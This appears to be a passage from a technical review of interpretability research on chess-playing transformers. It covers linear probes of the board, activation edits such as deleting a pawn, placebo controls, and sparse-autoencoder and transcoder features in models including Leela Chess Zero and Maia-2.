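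The network also starts to compute its next move before it has finished working out the board. Davis and Sukthankar applied the Toshniwal model's final output matrix to the activations after each layer, which roughly shows the move the model would choose if it stopped there. In one game, the model had to choose where to move a bishop on c1. It eventually chose e3, which already scored highest at layer 2. Across the 1,000 games, the median cosine similarity between the intermediate and final scores reached 0.92 by layer 9 (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). However, the top choice often became final only in the last three layers.

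All these games stopped after ten individual moves, and at that point a model can often predict a sensible move from common openings without representing the whole board. Still, the early favourites are consistent with Nanda and colleagues' finding that Othello-GPT sometimes computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board.

Karvonen suggests that the model also estimates the players' skill, a third computation alongside these two. A probe that separated players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 was 90.5% accurate on the 16-layer model, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. Its accuracy peaked at the final layer, while the board was easiest to read earlier. Karvonen hypothesizes that the model estimates skill in parallel with working out the board and a range of possible moves, and that the estimate then influences which move it selects.

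### When different move orders lead to the same position

The sequences 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 and 1. Nf3 e5 2. e4 put the same pieces on the same squares. If a model reconstructs the board, its activations after the two sequences should be similar despite the different move order. Davis and colleagues tested this on their UCI model. They took 200,000 move sequences, grouped those that ended in the same arrangement of pieces, and kept the groups with at least ten sequences.

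At each layer, they calculated the average cosine similarity between activations from the same group and compared it with the average for the general population of activations. They expressed the difference as an effect size, Cohen's *d*:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean similarity within groups} - \text{mean similarity of random pairs}}{\text{standard deviation for random pairs}}$$

Activations from the same group were more alike at every layer, with *p* below 0.001. The effect size was about 0.5 to 1 in the early layers and rose above 5 in some of the deepest. Davis and colleagues concluded that the model's activations do not depend on the path taken to reach a position.

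A large *d* means that same-position pairs are much more alike than random pairs, but not that they are nearly identical. For example, if random pairs had an average similarity of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a *d* of 5 would mean an average of only 0.75 for same-position pairs.

Random pairs are also a weak baseline, because sequences that reach the same position are usually equally long and often end with the same move, and either fact could make their activations more alike. A stricter test would compare them with sequences of the same length that end in the same move but leave one piece on a different square. Ten games seldom reach the same position after the opening, so the original test probably provides little evidence about later stages.

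Shared tokens alone would not explain why the similarity increases with depth, but the model's representation of the board might not fully explain it either. The probes recovered the board most accurately at layers 7 and 8, while alignment was strongest in deeper layers, where the network is preparing to predict the next token. The same position usually leads to the same few moves, so some of the similarity in those deeper layers may come from similar predictions.

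Retaining some of the game's history also helps a move-sequence model at its task of predicting particular players' moves, because their earlier moves are evidence of their skill. A model that kept only the board could not make the estimate of skill that Karvonen's probe detected. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), which studies small models trained on PGN, likewise concludes that language models rely on the course of the game as well as the current position. A model can reconstruct the same board from two move orders and still have different activations, because it also represents how the game reached that position.

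### The cost of reconstructing the board

A network that receives the position directly can use all its layers to choose a move. In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, Junkin and Nathanson (2025) argue that this makes its task simpler, though they present this as an intuition, not a proof. They reason that a model trained on moves has to learn one function from the moves to the board and another from the board to the best move, while a model trained on positions in FEN notation needs only the second.

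To test it, they trained two character-level models of the same size, one on PGN and one on FEN. The PGN model used causal masking, the usual restriction that each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The FEN model did not. They also trained a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta on FEN with causal masking. FEN lists the ranks from Black's side to White's, so with causal masking the character for a black queen on d5 cannot draw on information about a white knight on c3. Tokens after the end of the FEN string can draw on both.

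| Model | Input | Attention | Chose Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character-level | PGN | Causal | 40% |
| Llama | FEN | Causal | 58% |
| Character-level | FEN | Unrestricted | Over 60% |

All three models made legal moves nearly 100% of the time. Junkin and Nathanson estimated the Llama model's rating at 2630 Elo, about 500 points above the PGN model's. The order in which a transformer reads the squares therefore does not seriously hinder strong play.

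The models also differed in other ways, so the experiment does not show how much of the gap comes from having to reconstruct the board. The FEN models learned from positions labelled with Stockfish's best move. The PGN model learned from games in which full-strength Stockfish played White against engines rated between 1200 and 3100, and it was trained to predict every move, including the weaker engines' mistakes. The Llama model also had the advantages of general pretraining and a list of the legal moves in its prompt. The two character-level models differed in their attention, and Junkin and Nathanson trained each model only once.

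Karvonen's results by depth suggest that a move-sequence model uses a substantial part of its network to reconstruct the board, because most of its layers come before the one where the board is most readable. Those layers also prepare candidate moves and estimate skill, so they aren't all devoted to reconstruction. To measure the extra layers needed directly, researchers could train two networks of the same design to predict the same moves from the same games, giving one the move list and the other the current board, and then add layers to the first until it played as well as the second.

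## Editing the internal board to see whether the model uses it

A probe can read the board from activations that the rest of the model does not use. Two studies of language models that work with ordinary text found that information a probe can read may have little effect on the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the features a probe relies on with those that influence a model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that were in both groups changed the answer for 13–27% of statements, depending on how many features were removed. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed the answer for 6%, and removing random features changed it for 1%. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), probes predicted which of three types of behaviour a model would show when it reasoned in writing. Adding a single probe direction to the activations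 had no more effect than adding random directions and did not change the type at any strength tested, although one type had too few cases for a firm result.

Chess researchers therefore test for use by editing the activations.

### What the edit does

The usual edit is one addition:

$$x' = x + \alpha p$$

Here *x* is the activation, *p* is a direction taken from a probe and scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength. To delete a white pawn from c2, a researcher takes *p* from the white-pawn column of the c2 probe's weights and makes α negative.

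The edit always lowers the probe's score for the pawn, so a large enough α will change the probe's output whether or not the model uses *p*. A later layer might read the square along a different direction, *r*. The edit changes that reading by α(*r* · *p*), which is zero if the two directions are at right angles. The model would then go on moving the pawn even though the probe no longer detected one. Evidence that the model uses *p* therefore has to come from a change in its moves.

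An edit can also have side effects. If another piece has the direction *q*, the same calculation gives a change of α(*q* · *p*) in its score. A full set of probes has 64 × 13 = 832 directions, but an activation in Karvonen's models has only 512 numbers. At most 512 directions can all be at right angles to one another, so some must overlap, and erasing one piece will change the scores for others.

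### Deleting the c2 pawn

In Karvonen's worked example, the model is most likely to move a white pawn from c2 to c3. Karvonen deletes that pawn from a copy of the board kept by an ordinary chess program and subtracts the pawn's corresponding vector from the model's activations. The PGN text still describes a game in which the pawn is on c2. Karvonen then samples five moves from the edited model and checks whether they are legal on the board without the pawn.

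Karvonen explains in *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, an earlier account of the experiment, that deleting a random piece would leave most of the model's usual moves legal, so an edit that did nothing would look like a success. Deleting the piece that the model is about to move avoids this problem because it makes the model's most likely move illegal.

Karvonen repeated the procedure on 5,000 positions, with these results:

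| Model | Edit | Legal on the original board | Legal on the altered board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | None | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers | Piece deleted | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers | None | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers | Piece deleted | 81.8% | 90.4% |

Without the edit, about 59% of moves were illegal on the altered board, usually because the model moved the missing piece. The edit reduced this to 8% for the larger model and just under 10% for the smaller one.

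The edit also degraded the model's representation of the rest of the board. In the c2 example, the probes no longer detected a pawn on c2, but they also detected the other white pawns less clearly. Overlapping directions are a likely cause, and this side effect may explain some of the remaining illegal moves.

Subtracting the vector worked better than the more elaborate methods Karvonen tried. Adding the vector for "empty" as well lowered the success rate, as did adjusting the activations step by step, the method Li and colleagues had used in Othello.

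### What a legal move can and cannot show

Legality is a convenient measure because a program can check it exactly. The rules determine which moves are legal on the edited board, even though nobody knows which move a model "should" choose when that board contradicts its game record.

The Othello tests also counted it as an error when the model left out a legal move, which was fair because Othello-GPT had learned from random games. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses a similar comparison, flipping or removing a randomly chosen disc and checking the new predictions against those for the altered board. A chess model trained on human games gives almost no probability to legal blunders, so the chess studies don't count omitted moves as errors and check only whether the moves the model makes are legal.

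The model could score 92% on the altered board without treating c2 as empty. The edit might only make it avoid moving the pawn there, while it otherwise treats the pawn as still present. Nearly all its other moves would be legal without the pawn too, so it could score close to 100%.

The column for the original board helps to separate the two. With the white pawn on c2 removed, White's queen on d3 can move there, which is illegal on the original board. An edit that only discouraged pawn moves would not produce such queen moves. In the larger model, 92.0% of moves were legal on the altered board and 85.4% on the original, so between 6.6% and 14.6% were legal only on the altered board. For the smaller model, the range is 8.6% to 18.2%. Without the edit, only 0.1–0.2% of the models' moves were illegal on the original board.

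Nearly all of these extra moves must land on or pass through the emptied square, because removing a player's own piece opens no other routes. The exceptions depend on PGN's rules for telling two identical pieces apart. General damage to the model would also produce illegal moves, but it wouldn't explain why so many of them involve that one square. This pattern is better evidence than the 92% figure that the model treats the square as empty.

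Legality is also a poor measure of how good the moves are. Karvonen used the same formula to change the 16-layer model's estimate of the players' skill. The vector was the model's average activation in games between strong players minus its average in games between weak ones. Adding this vector raised the model's score against Stockfish's lowest level from 69.6% to 72.3%, and subtracting it reduced the score to 11.9%. Karvonen had chosen intervention strengths that kept more than 98% of moves legal, so a test of legality would barely have distinguished the strong version from the weak one.

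An edit to the Scandinavian Defence shows both what a test of move legality can detect and what it misses. After 1. e4 d5, the model trained by Davis and colleagues gave 75.8% of its probability to capturing the pawn on d5. They then used the sum of four probe vectors to edit the model's internal board, moving the black pawn on d5 back to d7 and the one on e7 to e5. This produced the position after 1. e4 e5, in which the white pawn on e4 cannot move. The edited model gave a negligible probability to moving that pawn and 76% to moving the pawn on d2.

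Here the edit changed only Black's pawns, yet it stopped the model from moving a white pawn, which a simple ban on moving the edited pieces cannot explain. The edited model's push of the d-pawn was legal in the new position, but people usually play the knight to f3 after 1. e4 e5. It would be useful to compare the edited model's probabilities with those of the unedited model after the real moves e2e4 e7e5.

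### How strong the edit should be, and where to make it

The results depend heavily on α, the strength of the edit. When it is too small, Karvonen's models make the same illegal moves as before, and when it is too large, they output random characters. Karvonen used one strength for all positions in each model. Trying a range of strengths for each move and keeping one that gave legal moves raised the success rate to about 98%. As Karvonen says, this is an upper limit, because the strength was chosen after seeing the result.

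Davis and Sukthankar measured the effect of strength in their UCI model. They deleted the piece that the model was about to move, at strengths from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05, throughout the first 25 moves of 500 games. Their scale is relative to the size of the activation, so it is not comparable with Karvonen's. For each edit, they added up the probability that the model gave to legal tokens on the altered board. With a strength of 0.3, this averaged 92% on every move except the first, which needed a stronger edit. They found that

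$$H(n) = 0.3 + 0.7e^{-n}$$

gave roughly the best strength for move *n*, or 0.56 on the first move and almost exactly 0.3 by the sixth. The range of strengths that worked also became narrower as games went on. Davis and Sukthankar conjecture that the activations hold more detailed information later in a game, which a strong edit can overwrite.

The choice of layer matters just as much. Karvonen tried the edit on one layer of the 8-layer model at a time:

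| Layer edited | Legal on the altered board | Difference from no edit, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0% | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6% | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4% | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5% | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2% | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8% | +15.8 |
| 8 | 42.5% | +1.5 |

Editing only the fifth layer came within five points of the best result from editing several layers. Edits to the first two layers gave a worse score than no edit (41.0%). Editing the last layer made almost no difference to the score.

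In a preprint of their study, Davis and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in their 12-layer model. Edits worked best between layers 3 and 7, while the probes read the board best at layers 7 and 8. They suggest that an early edit fails because the model has not yet computed where the piece is, and a late one fails because the model has already used the information. If so, the best layer for an edit is better evidence of when the model uses the board than the best layer for a probe is.

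The preprint also breaks down the edits to Black's pieces by square. The edits worked consistently well on most squares, but those to a black queen on White's back rank did badly, and a1 was the worst square. Black's pawns promote on that rank, and the model had trouble with promotions generally because they are rare in its training games. Davis and colleagues suspect the two problems are connected.

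### Edits with probes and with sparse autoencoders

The published version of the study compares edits made with linear probes to those made with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a combination of a few learned features. Davis and colleagues hoped these features would separate pieces and squares more cleanly than the raw activations do, which would allow more precise edits.

The researchers ran each game through the model twice. On the first run, they recorded the square the model chose and the piece on it. On the second, they subtracted the vector for that piece, then measured how much probability the model gave to tokens that would be legal without that piece on the board. They tested points 5 to 35 tokens into each game, so no later than about the eighteenth individual move.

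Davis and colleagues derived two kinds of vector from the autoencoders. For the first, they trained a linear probe on the features and converted its weights back into a direction in the residual stream. For the second, they took the average features when a piece was on a given square and subtracted the average when it was not.

The abstract reports success rates of 88% for linear probes and 41% for the autoencoders. These rates are average shares of probability rather than the share of edits that succeeded. Over 498,058 edits, the model gave an average of 88.8% of its probability to tokens that were legal on the altered board. A token counts as legal if it can form part of a legal move, so the departure square of any piece that can move counts. Karvonen's test is harder in this respect because the model has to write out a whole legal move.

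The autoencoder edits' score of 41% was barely better than doing nothing. The unedited model also scored 41.0% on the altered boards, because it puts roughly 60% of its probability on its most likely move and the rest on alternatives that usually remain legal. The improvement was statistically significant, with *p*-values of about 10⁻⁵ or less, but with over 400,000 edits even a trivial difference would be significant.

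Davis and colleagues blame the way autoencoders learn. Training rewards them for reconstructing activations from few features, but not for matching features to a particular piece, colour or square. A feature may therefore combine unrelated parts of the position whenever that makes the reconstruction more accurate. They doubt that the main problem is the information lost by using so few features.

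Their own figures are also consistent with that explanation. Probes trained on the features classified at most 88% of squares correctly, against 95% for probes on the raw activations, so some information about the board was missing or harder to read even before any edit. On average, only about 14 features were active at a time, too few for each piece to have its own in most opening positions, which have around 30 pieces. The autoencoder could represent pieces on their starting squares with a constant term, but otherwise a feature would have to cover several pieces, and an edit aimed at one of them would disturb the rest. The comparison is evidence against these autoencoders as editing tools, but others trained with more active features might do better.

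### Pinned pieces and a placebo direction

The most serious doubt about this kind of evidence comes from *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The paper examines the 270-million-parameter board-reading transformer of Ruoss and colleagues, focusing on the absolute pin, in which a piece cannot legally move because it shields its own king from attack. In the PGN standard's example, the bishop on b4 pins the knight on c3 to the king on e1.

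A linear probe identified pins much better than three baselines, which used an untrained network, random labels and a bitboard (a list of ones and zeros for the pieces on each square). Beating the bitboard baseline means that the network has computed something a linear probe cannot read directly from the board.

The study then computed the difference between the network's average activations with and without a pin, and shifted its activations along that direction. (Patching experiments on Leela Chess Zero instead replace the whole activation for a square.) The shift changed the network's estimate of the position's value, which it outputs as a choice among numbered buckets. Taken alone, this result resembles the evidence from Karvonen's edits, where a probe can read a property and an edit changes the output.

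The first control replaced the pin direction with a placebo, a direction marking positions in which a bishop, rook or queen lies on a line with the king, whether or not it pins anything. If White still has a pawn on d2 in the example above, the bishop on b4 is in line with the king on e1, but the knight on c3 is free to move. Although the two directions were nearly at right angles, a shift along the placebo direction changed the value output more than a shift of the same size along the pin direction.

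The placebo comes from real differences between chess positions, so it tests whether the effect is specific to pins, not just whether the network reacts to a meaningful change. A random direction would have been a weaker control, because activations vary much more along some directions than others, and most random directions have little to do with anything the network computes.

However, the placebo should also affect a good network's evaluation, because a bishop in line with a king can create threats even when no piece is pinned. Its larger effect therefore doesn't show that the network ignores pins, only that a change in the value output is not enough to establish that the network uses its representation of them.

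The other control scored every available move separately and checked whether the network's recommended move changed. That move, which is the behaviour that matters in a chess-playing program, rarely changed, although the value often moved to another bucket. Suppose an edit lowers the estimated winning chances of three moves from 62%, 58% and 41% to 57%, 53% and 36%. Every estimate may fall into a new bucket, but the first move still ranks highest.

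In both the 270-million-parameter network and a 9-million-parameter version, probing and patching also had their strongest results at different layers. Davis and colleagues found the same mismatch in their move-sequence model.

*Fork around and find out part 3* revises an earlier conclusion by the same researchers about an attention head in Maia-3, another board-reading network. Causal evidence had led them to believe that the head detected knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. More carefully designed tests suggested that its main effect is to suppress pointless knight moves. The head did influence the output, but the researchers had misdescribed what it responded to.

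### Which board edits have faced a similar test

None of the experiments described here that edited a move-sequence model's board included a placebo like the one in the pin study. Karvonen compared edited models only with unedited ones, as Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues had done in Othello. Davis and Sukthankar's study of strength compared different values of α for the correct vector.

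Davis and colleagues also tried a random vector of the same length as the probe's. The model's top choice stayed the same in 98.75% of cases, compared with only 0.05% when they used the probe vector. This rules out the possibility that any disturbance of that size would change the top choice, but it is the easier kind of control.

Davis and colleagues also added the model's own activation from six tokens later in the game. The share of probability on tokens legal for the current board fell to 55.0%, while the share on tokens legal for the later board was 62.0%. They conclude that this vector carries too much information. Another reason it is a poor placebo is that six tokens are three individual moves, so the later activation comes from the other player's turn. That change of turn may cause as much of the disruption as the position of the pieces does.

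A closer equivalent for the c2 pawn would be the vector for a white pawn on b2, or for a white knight on c2, at the same strength. If either one raised the share of moves that are legal on the board without the c2 pawn nearly as much as the correct vector did, the edit would not be specific to that piece and square. The blurring of the other pawns in Karvonen's example is a reason to take this possibility seriously. The autoencoder vectors are a partial substitute, since they came from real positions and targeted the same pieces, and they hardly changed the score. But they were also less accurate for reading the board, so they are a weaker test than the vector for a neighbouring pawn would be.

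The second control in the pin study is less of a problem for the board edits, because those experiments measure which move the model chooses, and the edits almost always changed it. In Karvonen's results, the model also made moves through squares that the edits had emptied, which fits the intended change to the board much better than a shift in overall evaluation.

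## Features found without choosing them in advance

Probes find only the properties that researchers have labelled in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns features without labels, and researchers then try to work out what each feature responds to.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Karvonen and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on activations from layer 6 of the 8-layer PGN model. An encoder turns each activation *x*, with 512 numbers, into a longer list *f* with one number per feature. A decoder then turns the list back into an approximation of *x*:

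$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature's value is either zero or positive. The vectors *b* are learned constants. Each column of the decoder matrix is one feature's direction in the residual stream, scaled to length 1. If a feature for a knight on f3 has the value 2, the decoder adds twice that feature's direction to the reconstruction.

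An autoencoder with 4,096 features could copy 512 numbers perfectly without finding anything meaningful. Training therefore adds a penalty for using features:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the error in the copy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A larger λ leaves fewer features on at a time but makes the copy less accurate.

The penalty doesn't guarantee that features match chess concepts, and Davis and colleagues gave this as the reason for the poor results of their autoencoder edits. Suppose the model represents a white knight on f3 and a white pawn on e4 along two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. Two separate features would have a total penalty of 2λ. One feature pointing halfway between the two directions gives the same sum with a value of √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41λ. If the two pieces often appear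 together, training will favour a single feature for the pair.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) calls this feature composition. It also describes feature splitting, in which a general concept such as "punctuation mark" splits into narrower ones such as "comma", and feature absorption, in which a general feature stops responding to cases that a narrower one covers. In chess, absorption would occur if a feature for knights on f3 stayed off whenever there was also a pawn on e4, because a narrower feature covered that combination.

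A sparse autoencoder reproduces the activation it receives, so its features describe what the network represents at one point. A transcoder has the same two parts, but it receives the input to an MLP and reproduces the MLP's output, so its features describe steps in the MLP's calculation.

### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen and colleagues proposed two measures of how well a set of features matches the board. Both measures compare the features with 768 properties, one for each of the twelve kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. A feature counts as on when its value exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum.

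Coverage looks for the best single feature for each property. It takes that feature's F1 score and averages the results over all properties *g* in the set *G*:

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \max_{i,\,t} F_1(f_i > t \cdot f_i^{\max};\, g)$$

As an invented example, suppose a white knight stands on f3 in 100 of 1,000 positions, and two features respond to it.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
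|---|---|---|
| On, knight on f3 | 48 | 80 |
| On, no knight on f3 | 2 | 20 |
| Off, knight on f3 | 52 | 20 |
| Precision | 96% | 80% |
| F1 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Precision is the share of positions where the feature is on that also have the property. Feature B has the higher F1, so this property counts as 0.80 in the coverage average.

Board reconstruction combines many features. Karvonen and colleagues used 1,000 games to find every property that a feature identifies with at least 95% precision. In another 1,000 games, they placed a piece on a square whenever any such feature was on. This method uses feature A but not feature B, which isn't precise enough. It can still place the 52 knights that feature A misses if other precise features detect them.

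Each reconstructed board then gets an F1 score. If there are ten pieces to find and the features place eight, seven of them correctly, the score is 14 / (14 + 1 + 3), or 0.78. The final score is the average over all positions. As in the test described earlier, pieces on their starting squares don't count.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 autoencoders for chess and as many for Othello. These were the best scores:

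| Method | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The features recover much of the board, but less than the probes do. In chess, the gap may be larger than the table shows, because an appendix gives the best autoencoder scores for piece locations as 0.41 and 0.67 and does not explain the difference. The probes also have an advantage because they are trained on the labels that the test uses.

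Coverage is much lower than reconstruction because many features respond to a combination of pieces, such as a pawn on e4 with a knight on f3. When such a feature is on, it identifies both pieces precisely, but it is off in every position that has only one of them.

Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders with 8,192 features scored higher on both measures than those with 4,096, although the two sizes looked equally good on the standard comparison of the number of active features with the effect on the model's predictions.

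### Checks, pins and forks

Karvonen and colleagues also tested features for properties that depend on several pieces. The table shows F1 scores for the linear probes and coverage scores for the autoencoders.

| Property | Linear probe | Best feature, trained network | Best feature, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| En passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
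| Player to move could give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Player to move has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| There is a pin on the board | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Player to move could capture the queen | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.09 |

The F1 of 0.54 for being able to give check is hardly better than the score on an untrained network. If a property holds in a share *p* of positions, a feature that is always on has an F1 of 2*p* / (1 + *p*) for it. For example, if a check is available in 35% of positions, such a feature scores 0.52 without detecting anything.

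The autoencoders' low scores for forks and pins may also be due to the chess model itself, because the probes did badly on these properties too. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent them linearly, and say that more experiments would be needed to find out whether it represents them at all. If it doesn't, an autoencoder can't recover them from the model's activations.

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) compared network designs by coverage and reconstruction. They trained 8-layer move-sequence models on PGN games and treated the hidden units of the layer 6 MLP as features, without an autoencoder. Their design, MoE-X, replaces the MLP with eight smaller networks, called experts, and sends each character to the two with the lowest predicted number of active units.

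MoE-X scored 0.428 for coverage and 0.840 for reconstruction, compared with 0.356 and 0.608 for a standard design that used the same number of weights per character. The two models predicted the games about equally well. An ordinary mixture of experts scored 0.734 for reconstruction. Most of MoE-X's gain over it came from using ReLU in the experts, which cut the number of active units from about 4,091 to about 166.

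The 0.840 is close to Karvonen and colleagues' 0.85, but the two figures aren't comparable because they come from different networks, and one is for an MLP's hidden units while the other is for the residual stream.

### Thirty features for check

The perfect score for check conceals a more complicated result. Kutasov and Steinberg spent five days examining 30 features, from one of Karvonen and colleagues' autoencoders, that had each been rated a perfect detector of check. They looked at the positions that activated each feature most strongly and sorted the features by attacking piece and direction:

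| Feature | Usual source of the check |
|---|---|
| 614 and 2381 | Rook or queen above the king |
| 2794 | Bishop or queen to the upper left |
| 3168 | Rook or queen to the side |
| 3911 | Knight |

These look like feature splitting, with "check" divided into kinds of check. But almost all of these features were also on in some positions that didn't fit their descriptions, and many of the other features had no intuitive description.

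Kutasov and Steinberg then set all 30 features to 30% of their maximum values in positions without a check. The model's score for K, the letter that begins a king move, rose from about zero to far above the score for any other character, so the features can influence the model's move. The edit also raised the scores of characters that cannot come next in PGN, so at least some of the features affect more than the response to check.

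The 30 features probably combine PGN's plus sign with information about the position. When Kutasov and Steinberg deleted the sign, the features almost never activated. But the direction of an attack depends on where the king is, which the sign doesn't show.

Without the plus sign that marks check, the share of the model's moves that were legal fell from about 100% to 60%. A player in check usually has few legal replies, so a model that ignored the check would probably do worse. The model also predicted the sign correctly about 97% of the time when the text stopped just before it, so it can detect that a move gives check. It must have some way of responding to check that these features don't capture.

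### Decomposing Leela Chess Zero

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied transcoders to BT4, a version of Leela Chess Zero. BT4 takes the board as input and has 15 layers, with an activation of 1,024 numbers for each of the 64 squares. Without searching ahead, it solved 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles.

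Lin and colleagues trained a transcoder for the MLP in each layer. In place of a penalty, it keeps only the *K* largest feature values and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{y} = W_D z + b_D$$

They used 16,384 features per layer, with *K* = 30 for each square. For attention, they trained a similar replacement called Lorsa, short for low-rank sparse attention. The value of a Lorsa feature on square *i* is a sum over all squares *j*:

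$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(w \cdot x_j)$$

Here *A* is the attention from square *i* to square *j*, and the bracket is a single number read from square *j*. Each term shows how much one square contributed. For example, a feature might be active at h7 mainly because of a bishop on d3.

The replacements approximate the original outputs. They explained more than 60% of the variance at every layer, but may leave a substantial share unexplained, particularly for attention in the middle layers.

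Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored features from 1 to 5 on how consistent the activating positions were and how complex the pattern was. They also scored individual MLP neurons for comparison.

| Type | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Lorsa features | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| MLP neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The players saw the Lorsa features without the contributions from other squares, which may have made those features harder to interpret.

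Because ratings like these are subjective, Lin and colleagues also wrote explicit rules for 21 features. A rule might be "an opponent's knight stands on this square". Precision is the share of squares activating the feature that also satisfy the rule, and recall is the share of squares satisfying the rule that also activate the feature. The table gives examples of each type.

| Type | Where the feature is active | Precision | Recall |
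|---|---|---|---|
| Piece detection | Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Piece detection | Own pawn | 100% | 100% |
| Source square | Start of the network's preferred move | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| Target square | End of the network's preferred move | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Capture | Opponent's piece that an own pawn can take | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Capture | Possible exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| Tactic | Own rook or queen lost because of a check | 71.5% | 11.6% |
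| Tactic | Square where own queen or rook threatens mate | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Spatial relation | Squares of the same colour as own king's | 100% | 8.6% |
| Movement | Squares a knight's move from own knight | 100% | 61.3% |
| Value | All squares, when predicted value is above 0.8 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| Value | All squares, when predicted value is below −0.8 | 83.1% | 77.7% |

A feature's precision should be compared with how common the property is. A preferred move starts on only one of the 64 squares, so 88% precision is far better than chance. Half of all squares share the king's colour, so a feature that activated at random would have 50% precision for that property.

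High precision with low recall means that the rule is true but too broad. The king's-colour feature is active only on squares of the right colour, but it is inactive on more than 90% of them, and the rule doesn't explain why. Lin and colleagues attribute such results to feature splitting or absorption. The source-square feature, with a recall of 1.7%, may be one of many that each cover a particular kind of move.

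Source- and target-square features appear mostly in the later layers. This fits the design of BT4, whose output stage scores each move from the activations on its start and end squares, so information about a move has to reach those squares. In 1,000 positions, Lin and colleagues found that the features' influence on the preferred move became increasingly concentrated on that move's start and end squares in later layers, until almost all of it was there in the last layer.

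The 21 features are examples from 491,520, and Lin and colleagues say that others remain hard to interpret. The rules show that features of each type exist, but not how common each type is.

### What the "value" features respond to

The rules for the two "value" features use the network's predicted value for the whole position, not the worth of a piece or square. In Leela, this prediction normally runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. If it is above 0.8, all 64 squares, including the empty ones, satisfy the rule for high value.

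Lin and colleagues' appendix describes these features more loosely, as active on squares with "a specific positional value", but its example refers to squares on "high-value chessboards". The high-value feature was active on only 41.6% of the squares that satisfied its rule. This figure doesn't show whether the feature was off on some entire boards or on some squares of each board. The test treats every square on a board alike, so it provides no evidence that the feature ranks squares. A position can also be worth more than 0.8 because of an attack on the king, with no advantage in material.

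### Changing features to test their effects

In one position that Lin and colleagues studied, White can checkmate by taking the h7 pawn with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8% and gave a pawn capture on g7 35.8%. When they switched off the feature that detects White's pawns, on g2 only, the probability of the mating move rose to 90.6%. Removing the g2 pawn from the board raised it to 91.7%.

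The close match between the edit and a real change to the input is good evidence that the feature carries the network's information about that pawn. This comparison is a stricter test than checking whether the output moves in the expected direction.

Another Lorsa feature marks squares that an opponent's rook defends along its rank. Copying its value from g7, which a rook on f7 does defend, to h7 cut the probability of the mating move to 9.3%, as one would expect if the rook also guarded h7. (The published rule for this feature names a knight where the description names a rook, which is probably a slip.)

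Lin and colleagues' explanation of why the g2 pawn matters is less well supported. They argue that the network overestimates the pawn's defensive role, partly because it treats the queen on h3 as protected. Suppressing the queen-exchange feature they associate with this protection raised the probability of mate by only 3.6 percentage points.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested features across many more positions. It used Maia-2, a predecessor of Maia-3 that predicts the move a human of a given rating would make. The autoencoders had 16,384 features and were trained on the contributions of the two MLPs, averaged over the whole position.

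Jiao and colleagues used 93 labelled concepts to choose among autoencoders of different sizes and sparsity. Sixty-four of the concepts were about piece locations, and 29 were about properties such as checks and open files. For each concept, they measured how well the best feature separated positions with the concept from those without it. They kept the autoencoder with the highest total score across all concepts.

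The steering experiment used a separate list of 172 concepts, such as whether a piece on a given square has more attackers than defenders. Of these, 71 had enough suitable positions. For each concept, Jiao and colleagues selected up to 20 features that best indicated it and multiplied their values by between 2 and 20. They chose these settings on training positions, then measured how often Maia-2 found the best move in new positions with steering.

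| Rating setting | No change | Random features | Concept features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% |

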